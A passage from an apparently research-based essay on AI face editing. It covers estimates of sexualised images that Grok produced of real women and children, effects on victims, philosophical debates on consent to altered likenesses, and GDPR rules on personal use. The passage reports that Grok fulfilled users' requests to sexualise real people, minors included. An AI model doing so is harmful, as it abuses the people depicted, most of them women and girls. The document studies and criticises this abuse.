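The best-known estimate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit. It took a random sample of 20,000 of the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok produced over 11 days from 29 December and, with the help of an AI tool, classed 12,995 as sexualised. Scaled up, that is about 3 million images, or 190 a minute. The sample also contained 101 sexualised images of children, which scales up to about 23,000.

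The sample is large enough that chance would probably put the larger figure off by no more than about 30,000 either way. The estimate for children is based on 101 pictures, so the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000 because of chance alone.

CCDH's definition of a sexualised image matters more. It covered photorealistic people in sexual positions, in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothing, or with sexual fluids. As Engadget reports in *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*, CCDH did not look at the prompts, so the total mixes edited photos of real people with people invented from a text description. It would also include a picture that a user requested of himself in swimming trunks, and Musk's own bikini picture. The figure is a sound estimate of how many sexualised images Grok produced, but it overstates the number of victims' pictures by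 an unknown amount.

In a narrower count for The New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran two AI models over 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January, one to find women and the other to find sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. At least 41% of the 525,000 were sexualised images of women, a share that comes to 1.8 million images over the nine days of heavy use.

Other counts from those weeks vary widely. The detection company Copyleaks conservatively estimated one non-consensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, according to Indicator. TechSpot reported that the researcher Genevieve Oh calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised. The two figures can't be compared directly because Copyleaks counted cases in part of the output, while Oh calculated a percentage.

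In *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) collected two million public Grok conversations from 19 February to 27 March, after X introduced its restrictions. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, and 50,041 of those could still be analysed. An AI model flagged 2,643 as conversations in which a user asked for a sexualised picture of a real person and Grok produced it. A human annotator confirmed 1,526 of these.

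In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. The rate is 2.94% without these cases and 3.05% with them. The researchers couldn't establish who had consented, so they treat a request about "her" or "him" as a sign that the person probably hadn't consented.

| Count | Period | Examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud | 25 Dec–1 Jan | 20,000 images | People in minimal attire | 53% |
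| CCDH | 29 Dec–8 Jan | 20,000 images | Anyone in a sexual pose or revealing clothing | 65% |
| Conger and colleagues | 1–7 Jan | 525,000 images | Women in sexualised images | At least 41% |
| Fontana and colleagues | 19 Feb–27 Mar | 50,041 conversations | A fulfilled request to sexualise a real person | About 3% |

The last row does not show a fall from 65% to 3%, because Fontana and colleagues used a much stricter definition. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) provides better evidence of a fall, because it compares its own figures over time. In those figures, the share of images showing people in minimal attire drops from about half at the end of December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January.

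A few users produced much of the remaining abuse. Fontana and colleagues traced their 1,526 cases to 839 users. The 170 with more than one case were responsible for 56% of the total, and nine accounts were responsible for 20%. Many users may have joined in December because it was a fad, but a small group was still doing it in March.

### Who was targeted

Most of the targets were women. In Bouchaud's sample, 81% of the people in minimal attire appeared to be women, and Fontana and colleagues coded 81% of targets as feminine-presenting. Most of the requesters appeared to be men, but only about 30% of their profile pictures showed a face. Software classified 83% of those faces as male.

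Estimates of how many targets were famous differ. Bouchaud found recognisable public figures in 6% of all the images and concluded that the large majority showed ordinary users or minor influencers. Fontana and colleagues counted only sexualised targets and classed 24% as celebrities, 25% as content creators and 23% as private individuals. But their AI model assigned the right public role only 52% of the time, mostly because it confused private individuals with content creators and others. They think the true share of private individuals is probably higher. Among the people named, Musk was one of the most frequent targets.

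Children were among the targets too. Bouchaud found 30 images of girls or very young women in minimal attire among the 20,000. Most of the other cases involved teenagers who had posted a picture of themselves with a harmless request, such as to appear as a ballerina. Other users then replied with sexual or degrading requests about the same girl, and Grok carried them out. In January the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse images, reported in *Dark web users cite Grok as tool for making 'criminal imagery'* (2026) that dark web users were sharing criminal images of girls that they said Grok had made.

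Abusive requests targeted faces as well as clothes. Users had Grok put a swastika bikini on a Holocaust survivor, and a bikini on the body of a woman whom an immigration agent had shot dead, according to Indicator. Fontana and colleagues found requests to change the expression or facial features, for instance to open the mouth or stick out the tongue, in 5.1% of their confirmed cases, or about 78 conversations. Adding a smile can be as degrading as changing the clothes, since it makes the victim seem to be enjoying what is shown.

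### Effects on victims

Conger and colleagues quote a woman's 5 January post about a sexualised picture of herself: "I didn't give you my permission." Schuman called her fake advertisements "so violating". These reactions show distress at the time, but little about what happens months later.

Evidence of the harm to victims comes from research on image-based sexual abuse more generally (making or sharing sexual images of someone without their consent). Fontana and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Clare McGlynn and colleagues interviewed 75 people. The interviewees described harm that went well beyond the first shock, including broken relationships, isolation and a feeling that their whole existence was under threat. The interviews took place before anyone could make such an image from a photo and a typed sentence, so the findings apply to generated images by analogy.

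Much of the harm described in the interviews comes from how other people behave, which depends on what they believe they are seeing. The experiments on AI faces suggest that many people won't be able to tell that an image is generated, and even viewers who know it is fake can use it to humiliate the victim. A generated image may still hurt less than a real one in some ways, because it reveals nothing real about the victim's body. In a 2024 survey that Fontana and colleagues also cite, US participants strongly opposed making such images as well as sharing them.

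The images are also hard to remove. CCDH found that 29% of the sexualised images of children in its sample were still accessible on X on 15 January, and that images remained available at their direct addresses even after X had removed the posts. In an earlier experiment, researchers reported images to X as non-consensual nudity, and none were removed within three weeks. X promptly removed images that they reported as copyright violations.

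AI Forensics argues that laws and policies focus too narrowly on explicit content, citing the example of an edit that removes a Muslim woman's hijab. A nudity detector would not flag that picture, yet it may harm her as badly as an edit showing someone else in a bikini would harm that person.

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) cites surveys in which about 15% of US high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a sexually explicit deepfake. The two figures measure different things, and neither gives the share of teenagers who have been victims.

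### Which harms have numbers?

Researchers could count sexual images on X because Grok posted them publicly and software can detect bikinis. Fontana and colleagues requested data from X under European law, but X refused, so they sampled Grok's replies using ten accounts of their own. Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X also blocked research by AlgorithmWatch, and that the problem on the platform extends well beyond Grok.

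Private use is much less visible. AI Forensics looked at about 2,000 conversations from Grok's own service and found that the overwhelming majority contained nudity or sexual activity. Nobody knows how those conversations compare with the rest, so they can't be used to estimate a total. There is also no reliable total for programs that people run on their own computers.

Cases of fake endorsements are well documented, and there are rough counts of the advertisements, but there is little reliable evidence of losses. The public record of misuse in identity checks consists of police cases and suspicion reports. There are hardly any figures on false expressions. Fontana and colleagues counted requests to change a face, but only within sexual images, and their category combines expressions with other facial features. Sexual abuse may well be the largest of these harms, but it dominates the statistics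 partly because it is the easiest to count.

Some widely quoted figures are also less well supported than they seem. AI Forensics sampled Grok's images carefully, but in the same brief it repeats that deepfakes have increased by 550% since 2019 and that 99% of them target women and girls. Both figures come from a single 2023 report by the company Home Security Heroes, which predates Grok's images.

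### Did few-photo generation cause the abuse?

People were making fake sexual images with Photoshop long before diffusion models existed. Diffusion models reduced the skill, time and source material needed for each image.

*From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes an earlier period dominated by face-swap programs such as DeepFaceLab, which only skilled users could operate. The largest forum of that time, MrDeepFakes, limited its targets to celebrities. At its peak in 2023, it hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people. Anonymous users now request images on the message board 4chan, where no explicit rule limits who may be a target.

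A LoRA is a small add-on file that can adapt an image generator to depict a particular person. Hawkins and colleagues found almost 35,000 downloadable models built to depict identifiable people, mostly on the website Civitai, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the approximately 2,000 they examined closely, 96% targeted women. A model took as few as 20 photos and 15 minutes to make on a good home computer. The targets included Instagram users with fewer than 10,000 followers. Hardly anyone would have spent the days that older tools required to depict them.

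Editors that need one photo and no training removed most of the remaining obstacles to misuse. Fontana and colleagues describe the old process as four steps: find a tool, get a photo, generate the picture in private and publish it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all four by posting a single reply.

The timing in the Grok case suggests that the technique was necessary for the misuse but did not trigger it. Grok could already undress people in photos in May 2025, but it posted relatively few images of any kind until late December. The surge came when xAI had made editing easy, its owner had advertised the feature to a very large audience, and the results appeared in public. The share of revealing images then fell within two weeks, although the underlying models could still generate them. Decisions about who could use the tool, and for what, seem to have mattered more than any advance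 in image generation that month.

The technique mattered even less for the arrest photo. A competent retoucher could have added the tears years ago, and governments employ retouchers. AI made the edit quick enough to publish on the same day as the original, which helps when people are forming their first impression. In fraudulent advertisements, AI mostly widens the range of people whose faces can be used, because a fraudster who once needed hours of footage of a politician can now use a blogger's selfie.

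The link between these tools and misuse is closest in identity checks. Some checks ask the person to blink or smile, and a photo from a stolen ID card was no use against them until software could animate the face.

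## Whose consent is needed, and for what?

Opening Engel's eyes in a group photo and adding tears to Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest photo are technically much the same edit. The main moral difference is that Engel probably wouldn't mind, while Levy Armstrong plainly did. Consent therefore matters a great deal, but the word covers several different agreements, and giving one doesn't necessarily mean giving the others.

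### Six things to agree to

Suppose Ana poses for a friend's photo at a party, and the friend later uses it to generate a picture of her laughing. The friend may take up to six steps in the process, and Ana could accept or refuse each one.

| Step | What it adds | Why Ana might accept the earlier steps and refuse this one |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the photo | A record of a real moment | She came for the party, not for pictures |
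| Uploading it to an image service | A copy on a company's servers | She trusts her friend but not the company |
| Training a model on it | A file that can produce her face again and again | One edit doesn't require a lasting model of her |
| Generating a given expression | A picture of a feeling she may not have had | She likes the laugh but would hate to see herself crying |
| Keeping the picture or the model | The chance to use it years later | She agreed to a joke for one evening |
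| Sharing the result | Viewers who don't know how the friend made it | The joke was for people who were at the party |

Benn (2025), in *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, explains that these permissions are separate because an act can be acceptable when an image of it is not. For example, a witness may testify in a British court, but photographing the witness there is illegal. A couple who have sex in a rented flat have consented to the sex but not to the owner's hidden camera. The difference is greater with generated pictures. When Ana posed, she accepted a record of how she looked, but the generated laugh isn't a record of anything.

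Training a model on someone's photos calls for more care than making a single edit, because the model can be reused. If a friend trains one on Ana's photos, for example, the friend could later use it to make her look drunk, frightened or in love.

One short conversation can cover consent for several steps if the person understands what will happen. *BabelFake* (2026), a collection of videos for testing deepfake detectors, used a consent form that could serve as a model. The form states in plain words that a deepfake can change a person's face, voice, expressions or speech. It also covers the purpose, the risks and participants' rights over deletion, and includes a promise that the generated videos won't be misleading or harmful. Someone editing a friend's party photo doesn't need a form and can cover the same points in a sentence or two.

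Clicking "accept" on an app's terms is a much weaker form of consent. Benn points out that users rarely understand what they are agreeing to, and often can't practically refuse a service they depend on. Other people's photos raise a simpler problem, because only Ana's friend accepted the terms.

### Why an unwanted picture can wrong someone

In most of the cases in the previous section, the harm explains what was wrong. It is harder to say whether an unwanted picture wrongs a person when it does little or no harm.

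De Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether a deepfake is wrong depends on whether the person would object to how it portrays them, whether it deceives viewers, and what its maker intended. The person's objection matters most. De Ruiter starts from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should treat another person merely as a means, and adds that a face is more than a possession. People recognise us by our faces and we recognise ourselves by them, so a realistic fake interferes with how others know who we are. Women have described wanting to shout "That's not me!" after finding themselves in deepfake pornography.

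De Ruiter calls the interest at stake a right to digital self-representation. It forbids others to manipulate people's image in very realistic footage that shows them in ways they would object to, but it doesn't let people dictate every picture of themselves. By this test, the edit to Engel's eyes is fine, since she would hardly object and nobody means her any harm. The arrest photo fails the test on every point.

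A fake recording can be wrong even if the person shown consents to it. De Ruiter imagines an extremist politician who agrees to let his campaign order a fake recording of him insulting a minority, in the hope of stirring up ethnic tension. The recording is openly labelled as fake, so nobody is deceived, but it is still wrong because of its purpose.

Rini and Cohen (2022), in *Deepfakes, Deep Harms*, argue that a fake can hurt the person it shows even if nobody believes it, because it may force that person to speak. Their example is an old story, almost certainly untrue, in which Lyndon Johnson wants to spread a rumour that an opponent has sex with pigs. Johnson knows that nobody will believe it but wants to make the man deny it. Rini and Cohen call this illocutionary harm, meaning harm to someone as a speaker. Levy Armstrong's case is a good example. She won the argument about whether she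 had cried, but she had to have that argument when she presumably wanted to talk about the protest.

Rini and Cohen also worry that faked video could undermine people's trust in their own memories. In one experiment they cite, researchers showed people faked video of themselves cheating at a gambling game. Participants signed false confessions, and many invented reasons why they might have cheated. Rini and Cohen imagine someone gradually altering a victim's party and dinner videos until the victim no longer trusts their own memory. They call this "panoptic gaslighting" and admit that it is the most speculative of their harms. Changing facial expressions would be a natural way to do it, since few people remember exactly how they looked at a dinner a year ago.

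Rini and Cohen concede that a forged letter or a rumour could in principle cause the same kinds of harm. So if the wrong lies in the picture's effect on the person, a skilled retoucher needs that person's consent as much as someone using an app does.

### A picture nobody else ever sees

The philosopher Carl Öhman devised a case that arguments from harm do not easily cover, and *Deepfakes at face value* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) examines it in detail. A woman posts pictures of herself online, and a man uses them to make a sexual deepfake of her. She can never find out, and nobody else can ever see it. Öhman expects most people to feel that the man is still doing something wrong. But most people don't condemn a private sexual fantasy about the same woman, which is also an image built from her public appearance. It is hard to justify both reactions, and Öhman calls this the pervert's dilemma.

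His own solution is to judge the practice as a whole instead of the single picture. Taken alone, he argues, the man's deepfake is no worse than a fantasy. But men make most of these pictures, mostly of women, and the practice helps to reduce women to sexual objects. Mahr (2026), in *Sexualized deepfakes as a socio-technical continuation of gendered power*, similarly argues that the central harm is making and circulating the images without consent, whether or not they deceive anyone.

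Kirkpatrick accepts that this explains why the practice is so damaging, but doubts that it explains the wrong done to the person in the picture. Kirkpatrick expects most people to think that a deepfake of a rich, white, heterosexual Western man wrongs him too, although it does nothing to oppress men.

The philosophers Story and Jenkins, whom Kirkpatrick also discusses, argue that people have an interest in shaping their own relations with others, and that anyone who deliberately spreads a false representation of them tampers with their social identity. This explains what is wrong with the arrest photo but not with the picture in Öhman's case, because a picture that nobody sees can't change what anyone thinks of the woman. Story and Jenkins accept that such a picture may not be inherently wrong.

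Kirkpatrick wants an account that also covers private pictures, and bases it on people's authority over their own image. Suppose you owe someone £50 and intend to pay, but he steals your chequebook and forges a cheque for that amount. He gets only what you owed him, but he has still wronged you, because only you had the authority to sign. Kirkpatrick argues that people likewise have an interest in deciding who uses their image and how, and in being the only source of the actions their image is shown performing. On this view, someone who generates a performance from another person's features has forged it, even if it is accurate, private or clearly labelled.

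The argument is strong for sexual images but gives odd results for ordinary ones. Suppose Ana laughed at the party, nobody caught it on camera, and her friend later generates the laugh as a keepsake. By the logic of the forged cheque, the friend has wronged her, if only slightly, unless she agreed. Most people would probably see little wrong with it. De Ruiter's test seems better here, because it depends on whether Ana would object and doesn't require her agreement to every harmless change. Kirkpatrick can reply that friends who pose together already give each other some unspoken permission. That is plausible, but it makes his rule much less strict than it first sounds.

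### Drawings, daydreams and satire

The best argument against requiring consent is that people already accept similar uses of someone's likeness without it. Kirkpatrick lists four examples that critics could raise: a customer shows a hairdresser a stranger's photo, a hobbyist paints a celebrity from a public picture, an animator draws a politician in an embarrassing scene, and someone looks at a yearbook photo and has a sexual daydream. None of them asks permission, and few people think they should. By this reasoning, if a pencil portrait of a smiling neighbour is harmless, generating the same smile with software should not require her consent.

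History gives this argument some support. Benn notes that Victorian portrait studios routinely removed wrinkles and freckles and slimmed waists. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* suggests that people could make deepfakes less harmful by doubting all images, as they had reason to before photography. *Deepfakes and Dishonesty* describes a "rising counter-chorus" against the idea that deepfakes are essentially bad. De Ruiter is in a sense part of it, since she argues in *Why we should rethink our moral intuitions about deepfakes* that unsettling our ideas of authenticity doesn't make deepfakes unethical.

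Kirkpatrick answers that a drawing depicts a person while a deepfake simulates them. The artist interprets a face through her own skill, and viewers see the drawing as her work about somebody. Deepfake software processes the person's own features into something that looks like their performance. Even a private deepfake differs from a daydream because it exists outside its maker's head.

This distinction works well for the oil painting but is unclear in borderline cases. If a retoucher had painted the tears onto Levy Armstrong's photo by hand, the result could have been identical, and all the skill would have been the retoucher's. Kirkpatrick extends his view to some images made without AI, such as hidden-camera footage, but those show what a camera recorded. A hand-painted expression on a real photo doesn't fit easily into either category.

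Benn's account works better here. She identifies two ways an image can be "of us". It can look like us, and it can have a material connection to us, as a photograph does because light from our body made it. Resemblance alone may not be enough. In an example she borrows from Hilary Putnam, an ant's trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill, but the ant hasn't drawn Churchill. A doctored photo usually keeps both connections, whether it was altered with a brush or a diffusion model. Benn admits that the link breaks at some point, for instance if only one pixel of your photo survives, but she doesn't say exactly where.

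These connections alone don't mean that every change needs permission. For Benn, the need for consent also depends on what the picture is for. Her main case is pornography, but she expects the argument to cover pictures that advertise a product, illustrate an article about obesity or make a politician appear to say something they didn't. Expressions matter here because they show an attitude to whatever else is in the picture, so a smile beside a vial of weight-loss drug, for instance, is an endorsement.

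It is disputed whether a sexual picture of someone needs stronger consent than a picture of them crying. Benn thinks that sex is special, and gives the example of a proxy who may approve your surgery while you are unconscious but may never approve pornography of you. Räsänen (2026), in *OnlyFans and Deep Fake Porn*, argues that people who accept online sex work can't consistently judge sexual deepfakes to be worse than other deepfakes. One possible reply is that accepting a kind of work implies little about how bad it is to impose it on someone. Even if Räsänen is right, the conclusion could be that people should take non-sexual fakes more seriously.

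Much of the disagreement about private pictures also depends on the pictures staying secret, which ordinary users can't guarantee. A general image editor typically sends the photo to a company's servers, and a phone can be lost, hacked or picked up by somebody else. The person in the picture bears that risk without having accepted it, so even someone who agrees with Story and Jenkins about private pictures in theory has a reason to ask first.

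### What people find acceptable

In *Violation of my body*, Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024) surveyed 315 people in the US about hypothetical deepfakes of themselves, made without their consent. The scenarios differed in who made the fake and who saw it. In one, a friend makes a video of you dancing and sends it to a group chat that includes you. In others, the friend posts it publicly, or a stranger makes it. Respondents opposed sharing such fakes even more strongly than making them, especially if they showed a sexual act. Some were more tolerant of seeking them out.

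The opposition to making them gives some support to Öhman's intuition, though the respondents weren't asked to imagine a picture that nobody could ever find. The survey's other main result, as Fontana and colleagues summarise it, is that attitudes varied with gender, with the respondent's relationship to the creator and with views on sexual consent. Since every scenario lacked consent, the survey can't show how much consent would have changed the answers.

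*Attitudes Towards and Knowledge of Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery in 10 Countries* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger survey of more than 16,000 people. Respondents in every country considered fake sexual images harmful, women more so than men. About 2.2% said that someone had made or shared such images of them, and 1.8% admitted to doing it to others. Both shares are probably too low, since victims may not know and perpetrators have reason to lie.

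Neither survey asked about altering a person's smile. People may well tolerate that more than a fake dance video, but this is a guess.

### Friends and partners

Friends who pose for a group photo expect somebody to pick the best shot, and fixing a blink serves much the same purpose. It seems reasonable to do this without asking and to undo it if anyone minds. Asking becomes necessary when the edit changes what people would infer about the friend from the picture. For example, adding a smile to someone who looked solemn at a memorial service changes how respectful he appears to have been. Asking is also necessary when the audience changes, such as when someone moves a picture from the group chat to a public page.

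Because couples know each other's wishes better than other people do, informal permission is easier between them, but it is also worse when that permission fails. De Ruiter mentions a husband who made a deepfake of his wife appearing on a famous late-night show. The fake can't have deceived her, and it is hard to see anything wrong with it if she enjoyed the joke.

A woman interviewed for *Perception of Deepfakes among Bangladeshi Women* (2026) had used an app called Luma with her boyfriend to make playful videos of themselves kissing and hugging. After they broke up and she married someone else, her former boyfriend sent the videos to her husband. She was terrified that it would end the marriage. She had agreed to make the videos, but only for the two of them. Other women in the study rejected the idea that deepfakes could be harmless fun, because something made as a joke can resurface when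 the person is vulnerable.

As in her case, the perpetrators of image-based sexual abuse are most often current or former partners, according to *Traces of Abuse* (2026). It also reports that 22.6% of the 16,000 people surveyed had experienced some form of this abuse, involving either real or generated images. The finding about partners suggests that couples should agree in advance on what happens to the pictures, and to any model trained on them, if the relationship ends.

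### Children and the dead

A small child can't judge how a generated picture might affect them at sixteen, so a parent has to decide. Benn accepts that parents can consent even to invasive surgery on a child's behalf, but says no parent can ever consent to sexual images of a child. For other images, the comparison with surgery is useful because a parent approves an operation for the child's sake. Editing a family photo to open a toddler's closed eyes does the child no harm. It is harder to defend posting a stream of generated tantrums on a public account, because it is done for the parent's amusement and the child has to live with the pictures.

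Parents should be especially reluctant to train a model on photos of their child, since other people may get hold of the model file. Children can also speak for themselves well before adulthood. A ten-year-old who says "don't post that" has given a good reason not to, even if the parent is entitled to decide.

People may leave instructions about how their likeness can be used after they die. De Ruiter cites Robin Williams, whose will bars commercial use of his image and voice until 25 years after his death. Where there are no instructions, she would ask the next of kin, who are best placed to judge what the person would have wanted and to protect their reputation. Salvador Dalí had no surviving relatives and left his estate to Spain, so the Dalí Foundation there authorised a museum in Florida to generate a talking version of him.

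Relatives can disagree, as de Ruiter acknowledges. Suppose the only surviving photo of a man's late grandmother shows her looking stern, and he generates a picture of her smiling. It comforts him, but his mother finds it grotesque. He can reasonably keep the picture for himself, but sending it to the whole family is harder to justify, because his mother has at least as strong a claim to her memory of the woman as he has to his.

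He also has reason to be careful for his own sake, because the model will have built the smile from other people's faces. Given the experiments on false memories that Rini and Cohen describe, he might eventually remember his grandmother with a smile she never had. Nobody appears to have tested this in bereaved people, and some may be happy to take the risk.

### Public figures

Political satire is a difficulty for any rule based on consent, because politicians shouldn't be able to veto jokes about themselves, and most would if they could. Kirkpatrick permits a crude caricature because it is a drawing, but considers a realistic deepfake wrong even if it is labelled. Under de Ruiter's test, the subject's objections also count, and the targets of satire will often object.

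In a 2018 video, Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump, until a split screen reveals that the comedian Jordan Peele is speaking. In another video from that year, which Rini and Cohen describe, a Flemish party had a fake Trump urge Belgium to leave the Paris climate agreement. The character says at the end that the video is fake, but some commenters on the party's Facebook page apparently missed it. The Obama video warns viewers about deepfakes and seems well worth allowing. The best defence of it is probably that the public's interest in political comment can outweigh a politician's wish to control how his face is used. This is an exception to the need for consent, so it should cover only what the comment requires.

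Nobody has that excuse just because the person depicted is famous. An actor's public life doesn't justify generating an image of her in a bikini, and a fake endorsement isn't comment. The White House called its version of Levy Armstrong's picture a meme, but satire usually mocks the powerful, and here a government was mocking someone it had just arrested.

### When someone changes their mind

Suppose Ana agreed to everything, including the trained model, and a year later wants it all to stop. Her friend did nothing wrong by making the pictures while she agreed to it. But keeping and sharing them are separate from making them, and any new use would come after she has said no. Her friend should therefore stop generating pictures, take down the public ones and delete the model. Data-protection law has its own rules about withdrawing consent, but the friend's moral obligation doesn't depend on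 them.

Ana's friend can delete the model in a moment but can't recall a picture that forty people have saved. A promise of deletion is worth most when few copies exist, so it helps to limit them from the start, for example by editing one photo instead of training a model, and to delete the uploads afterwards.

Withdrawing consent is more awkward when other people have a stake in the picture. If Ana asks a couple to remove her from their wedding album, they can fairly object that she was there and that it was their wedding. If she only wants the generated smile removed, they lose much less, because they can restore her original expression.

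## What does data-protection law require when the use is personal?

Ana's friend ought to ask her before training a model on her photos, and delete the model if she changes her mind, but European data-protection law often requires neither. The law leaves people largely free to handle each other's data in private life. It does apply to the company whose software the friend uses, and to the friend once the pictures reach a wider public. The main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the European Union in 2018. Britain kept a nearly identical version after leaving the EU.

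### Is a generated smile personal data?

The GDPR protects personal data, which Article 4(1) defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A clear photo of Ana's face qualifies. Spain's data-protection authority, the AEPD, applies this definition to altered and AI-generated pictures in *El uso de imágenes de terceros en sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), a guide to using other people's pictures in AI systems. According to the guide, face, voice, body, gestures, clothes, tattoos, surroundings or relationships can all make a person identifiable, even after someone has altered the picture. A picture without a name still counts if people can recognise the person in the setting where it circulates, whether a camera or an AI system produced it.

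Under Canadian law, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada treats a deepfake as information about the person it appears to show, even if what it shows is false (*Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA*, 2026). By that reasoning, a generated laugh is Ana's personal information even though she never laughed like that. The GDPR supports the same conclusion because it requires personal data to be accurate and lets people have errors corrected, and neither rule would make sense if false data didn't count.

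Data-protection law is harder to apply to a generated face that doesn't depict a particular person. Matsumi (2025), in *The Concept of Generated Personal Data*, describes US detectives who in 2017 sent DNA from a 1990 crime scene to a company that drew a "predicted face" from it. Three years later, one of the detectives asked to run the drawing through face recognition. The picture is plausibly data about the owner of the DNA, but Matsumi asks whether it is also data about everyone who happens to look like it. Expression synthesis seldom raises this problem, because the user chooses whose photos to use.

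### When does face processing become biometric?

Article 9 of the GDPR sets stricter rules for some kinds of data, including data about health, sex life, political opinions and religion. A company may process these only under one of a few exceptions, such as the person's explicit consent. Emotions aren't on the list, so Article 9 doesn't usually apply to adding a smile to an ordinary portrait. It can apply to a photo of a patient with facial palsy, because the photo reveals something about their health.

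Biometric data is also on the list. Under Article 4(14), data is biometric if it results from specific technical processing of a person's bodily or behavioural features and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. Under Recital 51, one of the explanatory notes that accompany the regulation, photographs count as biometric data only when someone processes them with a technique that allows unique identification or authentication.

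An identity embedding seems to fit the definition of biometric data, since it is made to tell one person from another. But Article 9 restricts biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely, and an image generator uses the embedding to draw a face the user has already chosen. On this reading, Arc2Face would handle biometric data, but Article 9's restriction would not apply.

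The reading fits the wording, but it gets weaker as the service does more with the embedding. A photo app that searches a library for other pictures of Engel, so that it can edit a photo to open her eyes, has to recognise her. A company that keeps embeddings after the edit could also use them to identify the same people in a crowd. How the rule applies to face generators seems unsettled, so a cautious company would delete the embedding as soon as the picture is finished.

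### The household exemption

Under Article 2(2)(c), the GDPR doesn't apply when a person processes data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity". Under Recital 18, the activity must have no connection to a profession or business. The recital's examples are correspondence, keeping addresses, and social networking as part of such private activities.

The exemption is older than the GDPR. *Home is where the heart is* (Van de Sloot, 2023) traces it to the EU's 1995 data-protection directive. The directive was written when home computers and e-mail were giving private citizens tools that only governments and large companies had used before. The European Commission's first example of exempt use was a private electronic diary. The Commission reasoned that private use was unlikely to invade anyone's privacy, and that household activities were part of the private life the law was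 supposed to protect.

These reasons can conflict. Van de Sloot compares a parent who posts an embarrassing picture of a child on a social network with a blogger who urges readers to vote for Emmanuel Macron. The parent's post is closer to family life but could do more harm. Face generators weaken the first reason further, because one person at home can now make a convincing picture of a neighbour sobbing.

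The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) has read the exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), a Swedish church volunteer had used her home computer to make web pages for parishioners that light-heartedly described herself and 18 colleagues. One entry mentioned that a colleague had hurt her foot and was working half-time. The volunteer removed the pages when she learned that some colleagues disliked them, but the Court held that she wasn't exempt because anyone on the internet could read what she had published. Thomas Helbing notes in *CJEU, judgment of 6 November 2003, C-101/01, Lindqvist* that the Court has since confirmed this interpretation, including for published video recordings.

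In *Ryneš* (2014), a Czech man mounted a camera on his house after attacks on his family. It also filmed the public footpath and the entrance of the house opposite, and the recording helped police find two suspects. He published nothing and had a good reason to film, but the Court found that the exemption for personal use didn't cover him because the camera pointed outwards from his private space. The Court added that the filming could still be lawful without the exemption, given his interest in protecting his family.

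It is unclear how these rulings apply to Öhman's example of a man who copies a stranger's profile picture and makes a fake that nobody else sees. According to van de Sloot, the EU's advisory body of privacy regulators once left open whether people who gather openly available data for personal use are exempt, although the Court had taken a stricter view of data from the public domain. A regulator would rarely find out about such a picture.

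A recent English case shows how the audience can complicate the exemption for personal and household use. *The extent of the purely personal and household carve-out*, from Information Rights and Wrongs, describes how a member of the Greenwich Yacht Club wrote about another member's mooring payments in a club WhatsApp group and a Facebook feed, and set up a website called "barge-gate". He argued that the exemption covered all of it. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* reports that the July 2026 judgment did not treat all his activity alike.

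Under the last sentence of Recital 18, the GDPR applies to companies that provide the means for personal or household processing, even when the user is exempt. Van de Sloot explains that a social network or device maker processes the data for its own interests, commercial or otherwise. He wonders where the limit lies, for instance with a non-profit foundation that exists only to process data for people's private purposes. Free software that runs entirely on the user's computer avoids this question because its developer never receives the photos.

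### What the Spanish guide says about uploading

The AEPD divides the dangers of AI pictures into those that other people can see and those that arise even if nobody publishes anything. The visible risks it lists include wide circulation, copies that nobody can take back, added nudity, believable images of events that never happened, and reuse out of context. The agency urges the greatest caution with children, older people and people with disabilities. It also asks what harm the picture has actually done, for example at work or school.

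The second list is more unusual, because it applies to a harmless edit that stays on the user's phone. The agency states that uploading a person's image to an AI system is itself processing of personal data, however trivial the purpose. It describes what may follow:

- An outside company, and not the user, now decides how the file is handled.
- The company may keep temporary copies or backups that the person in the picture can't check.
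- Cloud hosts, moderation tools and support staff may gain access.
- The company may use the picture for its own purposes, such as detecting misuse or improving the service.
- Software may look for faces and bodies and store technical data about them.
- A security failure could expose the upload or the result.

The agency adds that the person in the picture usually doesn't know which system the user chose or whom to ask for deletion. Making more variants takes almost no effort, so a harmless first picture makes a damaging later one more likely.

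In a passage that closely describes expression synthesis, the agency writes that some tools keep a person looking the same across several pictures made from a single photo by analysing and reusing the features that make the person recognisable. The photo then becomes a stable base for any number of new pictures, rather than something the user processes once. This makes it easier to recognise or recreate the person repeatedly, in ways they didn't foresee. The passage is a fair account of what Arc2Face does with an identity embedding. But the agency doesn't call the reused features biometric data, so the passage doesn't settle the question about Article 9.

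The guide is much less strict with private users. The agency writes that many trivial or humorous uses have no legal relevance and that the law often protects them. It adds that many of the uses in the guide fall outside data-protection law when they are strictly personal or domestic, with no professional element and no sharing beyond that setting. The GDPR also generally doesn't cover the dead, so it wouldn't stop the man who generated his late grandmother's smile, though Spanish rules on honour or family memory might.

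These statements are compatible with the warning about uploads. Uploading is always processing, but the exemption can relieve the user of the duties that go with it, while the company keeps its own. The list of hidden risks is therefore mainly advice for users and a set of obligations for companies. Alston & Bird, a US law firm, reads the list the same way and notes that it concerns companies outside the EU that offer services to people in the EU.

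### Four ordinary cases

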